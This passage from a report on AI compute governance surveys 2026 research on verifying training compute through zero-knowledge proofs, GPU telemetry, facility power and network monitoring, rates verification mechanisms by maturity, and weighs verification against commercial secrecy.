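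Proofs about a finished model take much less computation. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well that model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations, and checking the proof took under half a second. The proof shows how well the model performs but not how much compute it took to train.

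Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, describe how a developer could prove the training itself:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined fingerprint of the training procedure, the data set, the starting weights and any limit it promises to respect, such as a maximum FLOP total.
2. During training, the chips publish fingerprints of their intermediate results, while a device that the auditor controls records fingerprints of the traffic between servers.
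3. The auditor picks a training step at random. The developer repeats it and proves that the results match the fingerprints from both sources.
4. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit.

The auditor checks only a sample of the numbers in each result. If 1% of them were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks would all miss the errors is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. The operations for each step come from the model's declared design, so the method amounts to a verified version of the parameters-times-tokens estimate.

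Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimate that proving training would multiply its cost about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their method to add 2% to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of the added cost would come from making the chips give exactly the same answer every time, so that a repeated step can match the original. Doing this slowed the training of a much smaller model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of splitting a model between chips, the available settings would cut communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the low estimate of added cost assumes that someone writes better software.

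They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of training's backward pass for even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof that uses the same arithmetic as real chips, since Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that proved one training step of an image model in 15 minutes. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would exclude DeepSeek-V3, one of the best-documented models.

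A proof that a declared run stayed under 10^25 FLOP also says nothing about the company's other chips.

### Power and network traffic

Training makes a site's electricity use rise and fall in a regular, recognisable cycle, about once a second. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Reading the sensors once a second caused no measurable slowdown, whereas a more detailed Nvidia profiling tool made workloads take 13 to 54 times as long. The method depends on hardware that protects the readings from alteration, which doesn't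 exist yet.

External sensors avoid relying on the company's own reports. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the power supply of a single H200 chip ten million times a second and distinguished training, serving users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that needs only two readings a second from a meter for a whole facility. In five-minute observations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The power data were simulated, so the method still needs a test at a real site. A 1% rate would also produce about three false alarms a day if an inspector treated every five-minute alarm as a finding, which is a reason to judge a site over a whole day.

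All these methods become less reliable when an operator deliberately disguises its work. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases.

An auditor may care more about whether chips are doing the work the company declared than about whether they are training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this by comparing a chip's electrical current with recordings of declared work. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier that looked only for training raised no alarm. The monitor worked only when its recordings included every kind of declared work, so an honest company would have to record any new kind of job before starting it.

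Estimating how much computing took place is harder, because the energy an operation uses isn't fixed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chip to calculate the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out. With power readings alone, the limit was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It fell to 0.059 times if the verifier could also rerun the declared work, and under the strictest of their other assumptions. For a cluster able to perform 10^25 operations in a given period, those limits are 1.16 × 10^25 and 5.9 × 10^23 undetected operations. Power readings alone are therefore useless for checking the EU threshold. The lower limit is well inside the Commission's 30% margin, but it assumes a perfect meter and separate evidence that the declared work really ran.

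Network traffic could supply some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes copying a cluster's traffic with passive optical splitters and storing timestamped hashes of it. A cluster of 100,000 chips serving 200 million tokens a second would send out only about 40 gigabytes a second, including formatting. The system is still a concept, but its parts are either established technology or commercial hardware that could be adapted, and a demonstration would need only one server on each side.

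### How the two 2026 studies rate these options

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. These are the ratings that bear on measuring compute.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; classifying workloads where the operator cooperates; coarse power monitoring; on-site inspection |
| Near term | Classifying workloads where the operator doesn't cooperate; registries that track chips |
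| Requires research and development | On-chip operation counting; guarantee processors; proof of training; secure environments that vouch for the code a chip runs |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval by several parties before a run can start |

The tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari estimates that the hardest will take six to eight years or more, with up to four years for development and four more before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Regulators can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. On the pessimistic estimate, that concentration could end around 2032, before the hardware is ready.

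The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and part of it is already out of date. In April, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use and no systematic tests against disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari reported such tests in June, and Kimpson and colleagues published simulated false-alarm rates in October.

*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) is more optimistic about known sites. It treats preventing violations at monitored sites and tracking newly made chips as solvable, and expects hidden capacity to become unmanageable first as thresholds fall. This doesn't contradict Ansari, because the optimism rests partly on last resorts that would enforce a limit without measuring anything. Inspectors who can't verify what a site is doing could cut its power, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.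 The paper says many of the verification methods it relies on for keeping sites running are proposed but unfinished. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

Ansari considers the deployable tools in the table sufficient for current reporting rules like the EU's, where the regulator has legal power over the company, and advises governments to fund the other tools before writing laws that assume they exist. A company trying to avoid reporting is also a weaker opponent than a state, so the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering costs more than compliance.

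### Does better checking expose more secrets?

The usual objection is that a check thorough enough to be convincing would also reveal valuable secrets. Arms control has the same problem, since an inspector who sees enough of a weapon to be sure what it is may also learn how to build or defeat it. The New START treaty addressed one version of this problem by letting American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

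AI may be a harder case because, as Ansari points out, anyone who gets access to a model's weights can copy them, which isn't true of plutonium. Access matters to the bounds that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, since the step from 1.16 to 0.059 depends partly on rerunning the company's work, which normally requires its code and data. Sensors can also leak information. Researchers have recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions, though a facility meter that takes a few readings a second presumably reveals much less than a probe on a single chip.

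Designers of confidential verification schemes reply that inspectors don't need to see a company's secrets. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme, the model's design stays private, and the auditor learns little beyond its number of layers and rough size. Petrie and Aarne would run the checks inside the cluster and export only the result. If a regulator needs detailed logs, they suggest releasing them after a delay, when the logs would be less useful to competitors. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning work on a small cluster that both sides have inspected and physically secured, and limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

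These replies are persuasive as designs, and the warhead covers suggest that partial secrecy can work. But the designs depend mostly on tools that the table lists under research. Of the tools available now, billing records and power meters reveal little about the company but also prove little. On-site inspections can prove more, but they expose more of the company's information. Ansari describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as "fundamentally in tension" and doubts that the conflict will ever disappear completely.

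Hardware checks also move some of the trust from the developer to the chipmaker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this as a serious weakness for international use, because a handful of companies control the designs. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders can look for hidden access, and requiring several parties to approve any change to its rules.
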